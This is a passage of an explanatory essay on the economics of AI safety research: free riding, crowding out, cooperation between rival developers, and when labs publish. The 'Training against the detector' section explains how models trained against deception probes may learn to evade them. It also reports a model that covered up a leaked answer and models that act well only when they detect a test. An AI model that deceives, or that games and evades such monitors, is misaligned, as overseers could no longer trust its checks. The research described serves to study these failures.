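This is the total for all four firms, not the amount from each. But every published unit helps four firms at once. Their combined gain is 40√X, and as a group they do best by continuing until

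20/√X = 1, so √X = 20 and X = 400

Without coordination, the four firms produce a sixteenth of the research that would be best for them as a group. In 1954 Paul Samuelson stated the general rule that the supply of a public good is efficient when the value of one more unit, added up over everyone who benefits, equals its cost. Each firm in the example counts only the value to itself and ignores the value to the other three.

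Secrecy doesn't solve this. If the firms publish nothing, each makes the same calculation and produces 25 units for itself. Together they spend 100, but if they all discover the same things, each has only 25 to use. Kenneth Arrow described the dilemma in 1962. Reusing knowledge costs nothing, so its efficient price is zero, but a firm that expects to give its results away has little reason to produce them.

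A firm may still benefit from publishing. Suppose each published unit earns its producer 0.5, perhaps because good papers attract good recruits, though companies' actual motives for publishing are more mixed. The firm's net cost per unit is now only 0.5, so research continues until 5/√X = 0.5, which gives X = 100.

| Arrangement | Total spent | Research each firm can use | Combined gain after costs |
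|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm keeps its research secret | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| All publish, each in its own interest | 25 | 25 | 175 |
| The same, with a private return of 0.5 per unit | 100 | 100 | 300, leaving out the private return |
| All publish and aim for the joint optimum | 400 | 400 | 400 |

When the four firms in the example publish their research instead of keeping it secret, their spending falls by three quarters and nobody has less research to use. Someone who measured only spending would conclude that openness had damaged the field. In 2025 Amodei asked for spending but not for publication, which carries the opposite risk that spending could rise without producing more useful research. In the example, four firms working in secret spend four times as much as they would on shared research of the same value.

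The shortfall is sixteenfold because the example assumes that each firm's benefit grows with the square root of total research. If each firm gained 25 ln X instead, firms acting in their own interest would still produce 25 units, but the joint optimum would be 100, only four times as much. The conclusion that firms do too little research depends on much weaker assumptions, namely that several firms benefit from the same research and each considers only its own benefit. Nobody knows the true curve for interpretability, so the example supports "too little" much better than any particular figure.

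### Crowding out

In the second row of the table, the firms supply 25 units in total, however they divide the work. If one firm supplies all 25, the others supply none, because another unit would be worth slightly less to each of them than it would cost. Each of the others then gains 50 without spending anything, while the firm that did the work gains 25 after its costs.

An outside donor runs into the same problem. If a charity pays for 10 units, the firms cut their own contribution from 25 to 15, so the total stays at 25 and the charity has in effect saved the firms the cost of 10 units. The total starts to rise only when the gift exceeds 25. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, proved for a much more general model that a small transfer of wealth from one contributor to another doesn't change the total supply. So moving a little money from a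 less safety-minded firm to a more safety-minded one wouldn't change the total amount of safety research if both were already contributing.

These offsets may not be exact when contributors have private information. According to Barbieri and Malueg, crowding out can then be less than, equal to or even more than one-for-one. AI companies know little about one another's unpublished work, so they can't adjust to it as exactly as the four firms do.

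The firms also differ in how much they have at stake. Suppose that one of the four gains 20√X because it sells itself as the safe choice. It will keep contributing until its marginal gain, 10/√X, falls to 1, which happens at 100 units, and the other three will contribute nothing. This is the simplest form of the "privileged group" that Mancur Olson described in 1965. The group's optimum rises to 625 units, so the shortfall narrows from sixteenfold to about sixfold, but one firm pays for everything. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* reaches the same conclusion about computer systems whose reliability depends on everyone's combined effort, where the party with the highest benefit relative to its cost does all the work.

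People are often less selfish than this. Andreoni (1988) showed in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* that if donors cared only about the total supply of a good, the share of people who give would shrink towards zero as the economy grew. Real charity does not follow this pattern, so donors must have other motives. Researchers probably do too, and some choose their employer partly for the freedom to publish.

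Treating units of research as interchangeable is also a problem, because some research encourages more. Anthropic's circuit-tracing method, for instance, led other organisations to do more tracing. If the first 25 units in the example produce a tool that halves the cost of all later research, the firms continue until 5/√X = 0.5, and the total rises from 25 to 100. So a finished result, such as a working detector, may well crowd out rivals' attempts to build the same thing, while a new method or a free library is more likely to attract further work.

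### Harm to people outside the industry

The example so far assumes that only the four firms benefit from safety research. Suppose that it also protects users and bystanders, and that this protection is worth another 40√X. The best amount for everyone is then 1,600 units, where 40/√X = 1. The firms still produce 25, because they don't bear the outsiders' losses. The best amount is now 64 times what they produce, up from 16 times.

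The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats underinvestment in safety as a market failure. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, and much of the harm from AI falls on third parties. The report's example is sexual imagery made of people without their consent, which harms the victim in ways the product's price doesn't reflect. The previous edition, by Bengio and colleagues, adds that firms tend to underinvest in safety under strong competition in markets like AI's, which have high fixed costs, low costs per extra customer and products that gain value as more people use them. It compares AI to early commercial aviation, where airlines with thin profit margins sometimes cut corners to keep fares down.

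Financially weak companies may have an additional reason to take risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI startups, despite their high valuations, feel pressure to survive as well as to win, and that this makes them even less careful about unlikely disasters. A firm that expects to run out of money next year has little reason to worry about an accident ten years from now.

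These arguments rest on theory and on experience in other industries, and they mostly concern general care, such as testing, delay and caution about a release. A company can be careless about releases and still publish excellent research. But a company that ignores the harm its products do to others will also undervalue research that would prevent that harm, whether or not it publishes the results.

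### One success, or the least careful firm

Adding up everyone's research is only one way to combine it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared it with two others. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for the same cure. Under a weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts, as with a sea wall that is useless if one landowner leaves a gap. He found that underprovision is usually worse under the best-shot rule than when contributions are added up, and much milder under the weakest-link rule.

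Discovering a new method is close to a best-shot problem, because one success can serve everybody. Suppose each of the four firms could make one attempt to find a reliable test for deception, with a 30% chance of success and a cost of 2.5, and the test would be worth 10 to each of them. The first attempt is worthwhile for the firm that makes it, because its expected benefit is 0.3 × 10 = 3. A second attempt helps only if the first fails, so it adds 0.7 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.1, which is less than it costs. As a result, only one firm tries. But the test is worth 40 to the group, so even a fourth attempt adds 0.7³ × 0.3 × 40 ≈ 4.1, which is more than it costs. All four firms should therefore try, which would raise the chance of success from 30% to 76%. This assumes the attempts are independent. If every firm uses transcoders and they can't provide a reliable test, the three extra attempts add nothing.

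Firms face different incentives when using the test. If one developer's model could escape and do damage everywhere, then everyone's safety depends on the least careful firm. Suppose each of the four firms gains 10√c, where c is the lowest level of care among them, and each unit of care costs 1. No firm gains by being more careful than the others. Together they gain 40√c and pay 4c, so the group's optimum is where 20/√c = 4, which gives c = 25. Each firm would choose the same level for itself if it expected the others to match it, so there would be no shortfall.

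Firms may still take too little care for two reasons. First, any lower level of care is also stable, because a firm that expects its rivals to stop at 10 has no reason to go further. Second, the firms may differ. If one of them gains only 4√c, it stops at c = 4 and makes any further care by the others pointless, although 18 would be best for the group. Varian points out that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more parties join, since a larger group is more likely to include one for which care is expensive. This is a concern in AI because new developers keep entering the industry.

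Published research can do the most good here. If a free, well-tested tool halves the careless firm's cost of taking care, the level at which it stops rises from 4 to 16, even if the firm becomes no more public-spirited, and the others have a reason to follow. Blomquist and colleagues draw a similar distinction in AI safety. They suggest concentrating resources on breakthroughs such as new verification methods, while making sure that basic safety measures exist wherever anyone develops or deploys AI.

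Experiments support Hirshleifer's ordering. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people contribute in turn under all three rules. The results strongly confirmed the predictions that free riding is worst under best-shot and mildest under weakest-link. Harrison and Hirshleifer also noted that there is generally far less free riding than the traditional theory predicts. The experiments did not involve companies with billions of dollars at stake, so they are better evidence for the ordering than for how much any AI developer would contribute.

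### Customers, courts and reputation

Many industries sell dangerous products without a collapse in safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, list the usual reasons in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Customers pay less for a product they know is unsafe, accidents ruin reputations, injured people sue, and regulators may intervene. The paper gives these pressures as the most likely reason that drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety.

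Askell and colleagues expect the same pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a neural network is, and even its developers may not know. If the first serious accident could be irreversible, waiting for accidents is a poor way to find out. No court can make a company pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns.

Varian's analysis shows what liability could achieve under better conditions. If a court made one of the four firms pay for the losses that its lack of research caused the other three, that firm would weigh the whole group's gain of 40√X and would choose 400 units by itself. In the weakest-link case, making a firm pay for every failure isn't generally enough. The court needs a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than a set standard. Someone has to know what that standard should be, and nobody can yet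 say how much interpretability work on a model is enough.

The 2026 safety report adds that responsibility for AI is divided among model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that the opacity of models makes liability harder to assign. An interpretability tool that could trace an injury to a particular training decision would help courts assign liability, but it would also make the developer easier to sue. A company confident in its training might welcome such a tool, but others might prefer not to examine their models that closely.

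Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines how far customers' interests can replace a developer's own. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The decisions come in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each business bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
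3. Each business decides how much safety training to add for its own version.
4. The businesses compete for customers.

If the chatbot gives somebody bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the business bears the cost and the provider doesn't. Each business's cost per unit sold is

*a* + *b*/*N*^β, where *N* = *k* + *n*^ρ

Here *k* is the amount of safety data the business collects, *n* is the amount the provider collects, and *a*, *b* and β describe how costs fall as the data grow. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suit each business less well than its own. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the provider replace 100 of the business's own. The business then collects 100 fewer, and its total protection *N* stays the same. The provider's data again crowd out the business's own, but this never makes the final product less safe.

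Competition between the businesses favours safety. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Because it ignores its rivals' losses, it invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. By Tsoy's formulas, four businesses selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), with β equal to 1, invest about 41% more than that level. Their investment is still about 6% below the level that is best for the industry and its customers together, and even that benchmark leaves out the harm that customers suffer from accidents.

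The provider, by contrast, collects too little safety data because it pays for all of its own safety training but recovers only part of the benefit through fees. If ρ is 0.5 and the businesses also collect their own data, a provider that charges by subscription and captures half of the surplus in each negotiation collects only a quarter as much as would be best for the industry. The businesses would be better off if they all paid the provider to collect more, but they don't because each bargains alone.

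Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are providers in this sense, so Tsoy's result is a reason to doubt that demand from business customers will fund enough upstream safety work. But Tsoy's model contains only one provider and leaves out rivalry between frontier developers. It also excludes catastrophic risks, and "investment" in it means collecting training data to reduce everyday errors, not finding out how an AI model works. Customers notice when chatbots make embarrassing errors and can push for fewer of them, but they are much less likely to notice, or pay to prevent, a model that behaves well only when a situation looks like a test.

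### When rivals cooperate without an enforcer

If all four firms would gain from doing more research, they might agree to do it. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make such cooperation more likely. They use a game in which each side either cooperates or defects. The four-firm example fits this game if one firm treats its three rivals as a single player. A firm cooperates by funding 100 units, a quarter of the joint optimum, and defects by funding 6.25, a quarter of the total when each firm follows its own interest.

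| Factor | What it means | In the four-firm example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A firm expects the others to cooperate | The probability *p* |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth a lot | 100 for each firm |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs little | A lone cooperator keeps only 9 |
| Low advantage | Exploiting others' cooperation gains little | A lone defector gets 169 |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is bad for everyone | 44 for each firm |

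A firm that cares only about profit cooperates if

100*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 169*p* + 44(1 − *p*)

No value of *p* satisfies this. Defecting has the higher payoff whether the others cooperate (169 against 100) or defect (44 against 9), so trust alone can't sustain the agreement; the payoffs have to change. Suppose that a firm caught exploiting the others loses customers and staff worth 80, which reduces its 169 to 89. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff for any firm that is more than about 76% sure its rivals will cooperate.

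Repetition can have the same effect. If the firms face this choice every year and stop cooperating for good after anyone defects, a defector gains 69 once and loses 56 in every later year. Cooperation is worthwhile if each firm values next year's money at 55% or more of this year's. An established company can easily meet that condition, but it is harder to meet for a startup that may not exist next year or a leader that expects to win the race outright.

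Askell and colleagues acknowledge limits to their framework. Firms can cooperate to different degrees, may defect without meaning to, and can't always tell whether a rival is keeping its word. The race depends on the first company gaining a real advantage, which is far from certain because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues also treat companies as motivated only by profit, which they call a worst case and don't find plausible. They use "cooperation" mainly to mean testing properly and being willing to delay a release. They propose shared research as one remedy, partly because working together can build trust.

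Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study a repeated interaction of this kind in much more detail, in response to Amodei's call to pace the frontier. Two firms choose how fast to develop their models, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, but once it is above, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the lower rate β with its rival's.

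In the simplest version, the risk above the threshold is a constant λ. Let *r* be the rate at which firms discount future profits. If both start at the threshold, each firm's prospects, as a multiple of its current profit, are worth

both race: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ)

both keep pace with safety: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

Pacing is worth more than racing when λ is greater than (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra growth that racing brings. Below that cutoff, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing, since either would do better by racing. Above a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing by both firms is no longer stable, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. Between the two cutoffs, both patterns are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

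With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances faster, at *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. So a risk of 0.3 is too low to sustain pacing when safety research is slow, but high enough to rule out permanent racing when it is fast. A firm that stays at the threshold gives up less growth when safety progresses faster. If interpretability can speed up safety work as a whole, it may therefore make an agreement on pace easier to keep, in addition to anything researchers learn from it about the models.

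But Fudenberg and Koh model only the pace of development and take *g*, the progress of safety research, as given. If the firms had to pay for a faster *g* themselves, both would benefit no matter which one paid, so the free riding in the four-firm example would return. Their result also requires both firms to know the risk and agree on it. If one firm put λ at 0.3 and its rival put it at 1.5, they would disagree about which game they were playing.

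Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can develop a model internally for some time before its rival finds out, it can race unnoticed and build a lead that the rival's later retaliation won't erase. In an illustrative case with *g* at 0.5 again, a risk of 0.7 and a discount rate of 3, the firms can keep pacing only if the delay is shorter than about 0.2 units of time, or about ten weeks if the unit is a year. With no delay, they could pace indefinitely. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as staff of the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay by tracking what a company is developing before it releases anything.

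## Why do companies publish safety findings, and when do they hold them back?

In the four-firm example, a private return of 0.5 on each published unit quadrupled the amount of research. Real AI companies have several reasons to expect a return from publishing, but they also have reasons to expect a loss. Some of these risks apply more to interpretability than to other safety work.

### What a company gains by giving research away

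Many researchers want to publish, because papers show other employers what they can do. A company that forbids publishing has to pay them more or do without some of them. Publishing can also lead outsiders to improve a company's methods for free, as it did when other groups tested variants of Anthropic's transcoders.

Around 1990, the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal pointed out that a firm's own research, besides producing findings, teaches the firm to recognise and use other people's findings. They called this ability absorptive capacity. A company with no interpretability team can read Anthropic's papers but would struggle to apply them to its own models. This mainly explains why companies do research when they could read their rivals' for free. It also gives them a reason to let staff publish, since people who take part in a field usually hear of new results early.

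One company's accident may also hurt its rivals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. It warns that a few prominent incidents anywhere could cause enough unease to keep everyone from benefiting from a technology. A company that fears this should publish a safety finding if

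*p* × *D* > *L*

where *p* is how much the finding lowers the chance of an accident at a rival, *D* is the damage such an accident would do to the publisher, and *L* is the value of the lead it gives up. Suppose that a method for catching flaws cuts a rival's risk by 2 percentage points, and that an accident there would cost the publisher $5 billion in lost customers and new restrictions. Publishing is then worth $100 million to it.

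But *D* can also be negative. If customers can tell safe companies from unsafe ones, an accident at one of them sends business to the others. At present customers mostly can't, because a company can easily show that its model solves a problem a rival's can't, but it is hard to show that its model is less likely to do something that happens once in ten million conversations. Refusals are an exception. Customers quickly notice which model turns down harmless requests, so a company has a commercial reason to keep its fix secret. Safety ratings that customers trusted would push careless companies to improve, but would also give careful companies less reason to help them.

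### The race to the top

Amodei believes that competition can spread good practice, and calls this a "race to the top". As Amodei described it in November 2026, it works roughly like this:

1. A company adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it.
2. Some job candidates choose the company for that reason. Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down.
3. Those companies become much more interested in the practice.
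4. Customers and the media sometimes push in the same direction.

He says the third step almost always follows once a few candidates have spoken up. He thinks the effect is strongest when the company that starts it leads the market, but he acknowledges that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

The mechanism should work best for practices that candidates can see. They can find out whether a company has published a safety policy, but not whether its managers follow it when a release is at stake. Rivals are therefore likely to copy the visible part first, which is roughly what happened with safety frameworks. In these documents, developers explain how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Thirteen more developers then agreed to publish one by early 2025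 (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* credited xAI and Meta with meaningful steps towards frameworks, but found their scope and independent oversight limited.

Job candidates may not have been the main reason companies published safety frameworks. The 13 developers made their promise at a summit of governments in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five companies published or updated frameworks in 2026 as American and European legal deadlines approached, and it found that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some of its panelists also questioned interpretability because "detection is not prevention", so a company may not improve its rating much by doing more interpretability research.

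The largest companies have also weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026). In the institute's ranking, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Amodei's mechanism doesn't prevent companies from weakening their commitments, since a company that copied a practice to keep up with a rival can drop it once the rival does.

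OpenAI adopted embedded evaluators within about two months of Anthropic, though on narrower terms than critics had hoped for. This is the quickest case of copying. The evidence of copying is less clear in interpretability. Amodei writes that Anthropic discovered the use of sparse autoencoders "in parallel with others", so DeepMind's Gemma Scope isn't plainly a copy of Anthropic's work. Circuit tracing started at Anthropic, but of the four organisations that joined its post on the subject, only DeepMind competes with Anthropic in selling large models.

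Companies copy one another's public practices, sometimes within weeks. The evidence that recruits cause the copying is mostly Amodei's recollection, and his company benefits from that account.

### What rivals can share cheaply

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the agenda's first edition, uses the term "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely. It compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing for sales. The 2026 edition suggests as examples certain verification mechanisms, risk management standards, risk evaluations, and the thresholds at which a risk demands action. It makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, but the scope of that exception is open to dispute.

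Bucknall and colleagues examined the dangers more closely, with rival governments in mind. Cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival more than another, expose secrets, or give somebody an opportunity to do harm. They compared four kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Why rivals can share it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as confirming how much computing power a training run used | It mostly confirms facts the developer already knows | Inspectors may learn about chips and security; a participant may build in a backdoor |
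| Protocols, such as rules for reporting incidents | They write down common knowledge | Participants may bend the rules in their own favour |
| Infrastructure, such as shared software and processors | General testing software gives away few secrets | The same resources can help build dangerous systems |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased content give away little | Ways of getting a model's best performance also improve the model |

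They judge verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. The 2026 agenda cites their paper but still recommends sharing some evaluations. The two positions are compatible if rivals share test questions but not their techniques for getting high scores. For instance, telling a model to "think step by step" helps evaluators see what it can do. It also improves performance on many tasks, and some developers have put it into the standing instructions of their reasoning models.

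A leader may even give safety technology to a rival. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

The four risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe suggest a way to divide interpretability research, though they don't assess it themselves. A general method such as circuit tracing resembles the permissive action link, because rivals can use it on their own models without learning much about the inventor's. A dictionary of features for a closed model would reveal more. Its dimensions would show how many layers the model has and how wide they are, and its labels could offer clues about the training data.

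### Why companies hold findings back

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) says the leading developers might not publish safety research because the results might help competitors or because staff might not want the bother of writing a paper. The second reason may explain a lot of unpublished research, since a short internal memo is enough to get a model fixed, whereas a paper can take weeks of extra work that benefits only outsiders.

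Companies also hold findings back to avoid embarrassment. When Anthropic reported that an early version of Mythos Preview had covered up a leaked answer, it gave its critics something to quote. A company that hadn't looked for such behavior would have had nothing to report. Readers can't easily tell whether a model has many faults or its developer searched hard for them, so a careful company that reports what it finds can look worse than a careless one.

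A common reporting standard would help, because outsiders would notice when a company left something out. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. Companies do report scores on alignment tests, but she finds it hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests.

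Companies also guard the details of their models, but sometimes publish them. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal pretraining figures for the first time, as the Chinese news site 央广网 reported in *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* (2026). The figures measure how well each model predicts the next token, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, models showed breakthrough abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki proposed the measure as one reference for industry safety standards. Competitors could also use the figures as a target, but OpenAI evidently accepted that risk, perhaps because companies can't agree on a common limit without knowing how close each of them is to it.

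### When interpretability helps to build stronger models

In 2023, researchers debated whether to keep interpretability findings secret because they might also advance AI capabilities, in the online post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* and its comments. The post recommended first showing a few trusted people any work with high potential to advance capabilities, and publishing the rest widely.

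Supporters of publication argued mainly that it was likely to help interpretability more than capabilities research, because far fewer people worked on interpretability. One commenter also quoted the argument that tools improve when thousands of people use them and fix small faults, which cannot happen in secret. On this view, making it fairly easy for everyone to look inside their models would be worth having AI capabilities arrive six months sooner.

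Others replied that the same understanding helps with both alignment and capabilities. One contributor thought interpretability had done little for capabilities only because it wasn't yet any good, and that researchers could also use tools good enough to align a model to make it more capable. Nate Soares said he would have researchers share findings freely among themselves but not with the wider world, and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Neel Nanda cared more about which projects researchers chose, because he thought research that would be harmful to publish was probably not worth doing.

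The participants already had one real case to argue about. Anthropic researchers had described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this finding to design a new architecture based on state space models, which carry a running memory through the text. These models need less computation on long texts than Transformers, the standard design, but were worse at predicting language.

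The team first looked for the missing ability. In one test, a model read a string of symbols containing a special marker, and when the marker appeared again it had to recall which symbol had followed it the first time. Attention, the mechanism in Transformers, scored 100%. Two existing state space designs scored 35.6% and 6.8%. So the team designed a layer called H3, which in simplified form computes

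output = *Q* × *D*(*S*(*K*) × *V*)

Here *K*, *V* and *Q* are three versions of the input. *S* stores the last few symbols, so the first multiplication can pass a value on only if the right key came just before it. *D* keeps that value for the rest of the text, and multiplying by *Q* retrieves it when the key appears again. H3 scored 100% on the same test.

The results on ordinary text were more mixed. The table shows perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for models with about 125 million parameters:

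| Design | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D, a state space model | 24.9 |
| Gated state spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated state spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap with the Transformer, which is a real gain from interpretability. The H3 hybrid with two attention layers beat the Transformer by 1.0. But gated state spaces, which had done worst on the marker test, beat the Transformer by 0.8 once they also had two attention layers. So most of the H3 hybrid's lead came from mixing two kinds of layer, and only 0.2 came from choosing H3.

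The idea did spread to other work. A commenter in the 2023 debate named Hyena as another architecture inspired by such work, and *Zoology* (2023), on efficient language models, cites H3, Hyena and the induction-heads paper. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports initial success in using attention patterns and other internal features to improve reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Another survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), finds that researchers increasingly use interpretability to edit, steer and design models. But it adds that models designed to be interpretable typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks.

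Spillover is therefore real and probably growing, but this evidence doesn't suggest that it accounts for more than a small part of AI progress. That supports publishing safety findings by default, with more caution about the rare findings about how to build a better model.

### Training against the detector

A model trained until a deception detector stops flagging it may only have learned to evade the detector, so Amodei wants interpretability kept out of training, like a hidden exam. He also warns against consulting the detector too often during one production run, even without training on it, because each change the developer makes in response leaks a little information about the detector into training.

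Suppose a detector misses a deceptive model 10% of the time, and a developer tests ten versions of a model, changing the training after each test, but every version is still deceptive. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview only partly avoided this problem, since the team kept the features out of training but fixed training problems that the features revealed.

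Publishing a detector makes it harder to protect the safety test that relies on it. A rival could train a model against the detector, and future models may read about it in their training data. But a trained detector generally works on only one model, so a rival that misused Anthropic's method this way would have to build its own detector and would make only its own test unreliable. A sensible policy would be to publish the method and its error rate but withhold the exact concepts and examples used in the final check. Embedded evaluators could then confirm that the withheld part exists and works.

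In early 2026, Goodfire argued for using interpretability in training itself. It compared ordinary training to an astronomically expensive lottery ticket, because developers find out what a model has learned only afterwards. A critic in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* objected that optimising against any interpretability technique eventually degrades that technique. Another contributor thought Goodfire's plan might be different, since it splits each training update into meaningful parts and selects which to apply instead of punishing bad thoughts, but didn't know whether this difference would be enough.

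In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained a model against a probe for harmfulness. When they left the probe fixed, the training loss could fall to zero while the model still complied with harmful requests. Updating the probe throughout training made the model safer and more honest, and new probes could still detect both properties afterwards. Some people had expected updating to be more dangerous, because it might push the model towards internal representations that no probe can read. The improvement was imperfect, since the model often changed the task or gave an empty answer instead of refusing a harmful request.

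*Features as Rewards* (2026) seems to contradict this. Its fixed probe worked, and the model learned the desired behaviour more easily than it learned to evade the probe. This is probably because the probe read a frozen copy of the model. The model in training could change what it wrote, but it couldn't evade the probe by changing its own internals. According to the paper, further optimisation might change the result.

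The training method matters too. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that toxicity remained detectable after training on preferences between answers, but not after training on example answers. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that training on a model's internals substantially reduced flattery, harmful output and cheating for rewards. But when the researchers removed a concept along a single direction, training moved it elsewhere in the model.

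Training on internals doesn't always ruin later checks, but the researchers who fitted new probes knew which concept they were looking for. A developer worried about a motive nobody has thought of doesn't have that advantage. Amodei's rule still looks right for the final check on a frontier model, but it would be too strict for research. Companies should publish experiments like these, because a developer that had to discover the fixed-probe failure for itself might do so only after releasing the model.

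### How much the companies publish

After adjusting for shared authorship, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 969 papers on generative AI from Google DeepMind, 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic. In safety and reliability research, however, Anthropic and OpenAI each have more total citations than DeepMind. All three have far more than any of the leading universities in the comparison, so what a few companies choose to publish shapes much of the field.

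The share of the companies' work that concerns safety is harder to measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify publications by their titles alone. The sample contained 59 OpenAI posts from ten years, 86 Anthropic posts from five, and 233 DeepMind papers from about three. These totals amount to roughly 6, 17 and 78 publications a year on all subjects, but the rates aren't directly comparable because a company blog and an index of papers cover different things. Counts also depend on how collaborative papers are credited, because company researchers often co-author or supervise papers that other organisations lead.

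Counts of published safety papers leave out the research companies keep to themselves, so a rise could mean either more research or less secrecy. Nobody has shown whether companies now publish a larger or smaller share of their safety research than they used to. Changes in subject are easier to see. In 2024, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found few or no papers on models that researchers deliberately misalign to study them, and predicted little increase in companies' incentive to publish such work. Anthropic's planted-flaw exercises are research of this kind.

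### Does a rival's research replace a company's own?

The simple theory of crowding out predicts that a firm will do less research when it can use its rivals' findings without effort. If a firm gains 10√X from X units of research and each unit costs 1, it will produce 25 units by itself, but none if its rivals publish 25. This prediction changes when the firm needs absorptive capacity, which is the ability to understand and use outside research.

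Now suppose that each unit of its own work enables the firm to use another tenth of the rivals' research, until at 10 units it can use all of it. With *m* units of its own, up to 10, it has

X = *m* + (*m*/10) × 25 = 3.5*m*

Each of the first 10 units the keen firm produces now gives it 3.5 units of usable research, so it produces all 10. It stops there because one more would add only about 5/√35 ≈ 0.85. A less keen firm that gains only 4√X would produce 4 units with no outside research, but it also produces 10 when the same 25 units are available from its rivals. Publication has therefore cut the keen firm's own work by more than half and more than doubled the less keen firm's. That may be a good trade-off where everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer.

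One company's interpretability research is unusually unlikely to displace another's, because most trained tools fit a single model. If Anthropic published everything it knows about detecting test awareness in Claude, OpenAI would still have to search its own models, though the published methods would make the search easier. The few known cases are consistent with this. Other organisations did more tracing after Anthropic described its method, and Anthropic expanded its use of sparse autoencoders even after DeepMind published negative results about them. General findings are different, because once one company discovers that a fixed probe can fail, the others don't need to run the experiment themselves.

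For most interpretability work, a company probably does more of its own research when its rivals publish, provided it already employs people who can use the findings. A company without such a team gains little from open research.

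## What have rival developers done together on safety?

Rival developers have dealt with one another directly on safety since 2023, at first through a small industry body and later through joint papers, joint tests and a series of promises in the autumn of 2026. Publishing lets companies help one another without any agreement, but they have to deal directly to share working jailbreaks, which nobody can safely post online, and to set common standards, which no company can do by itself.

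### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025.

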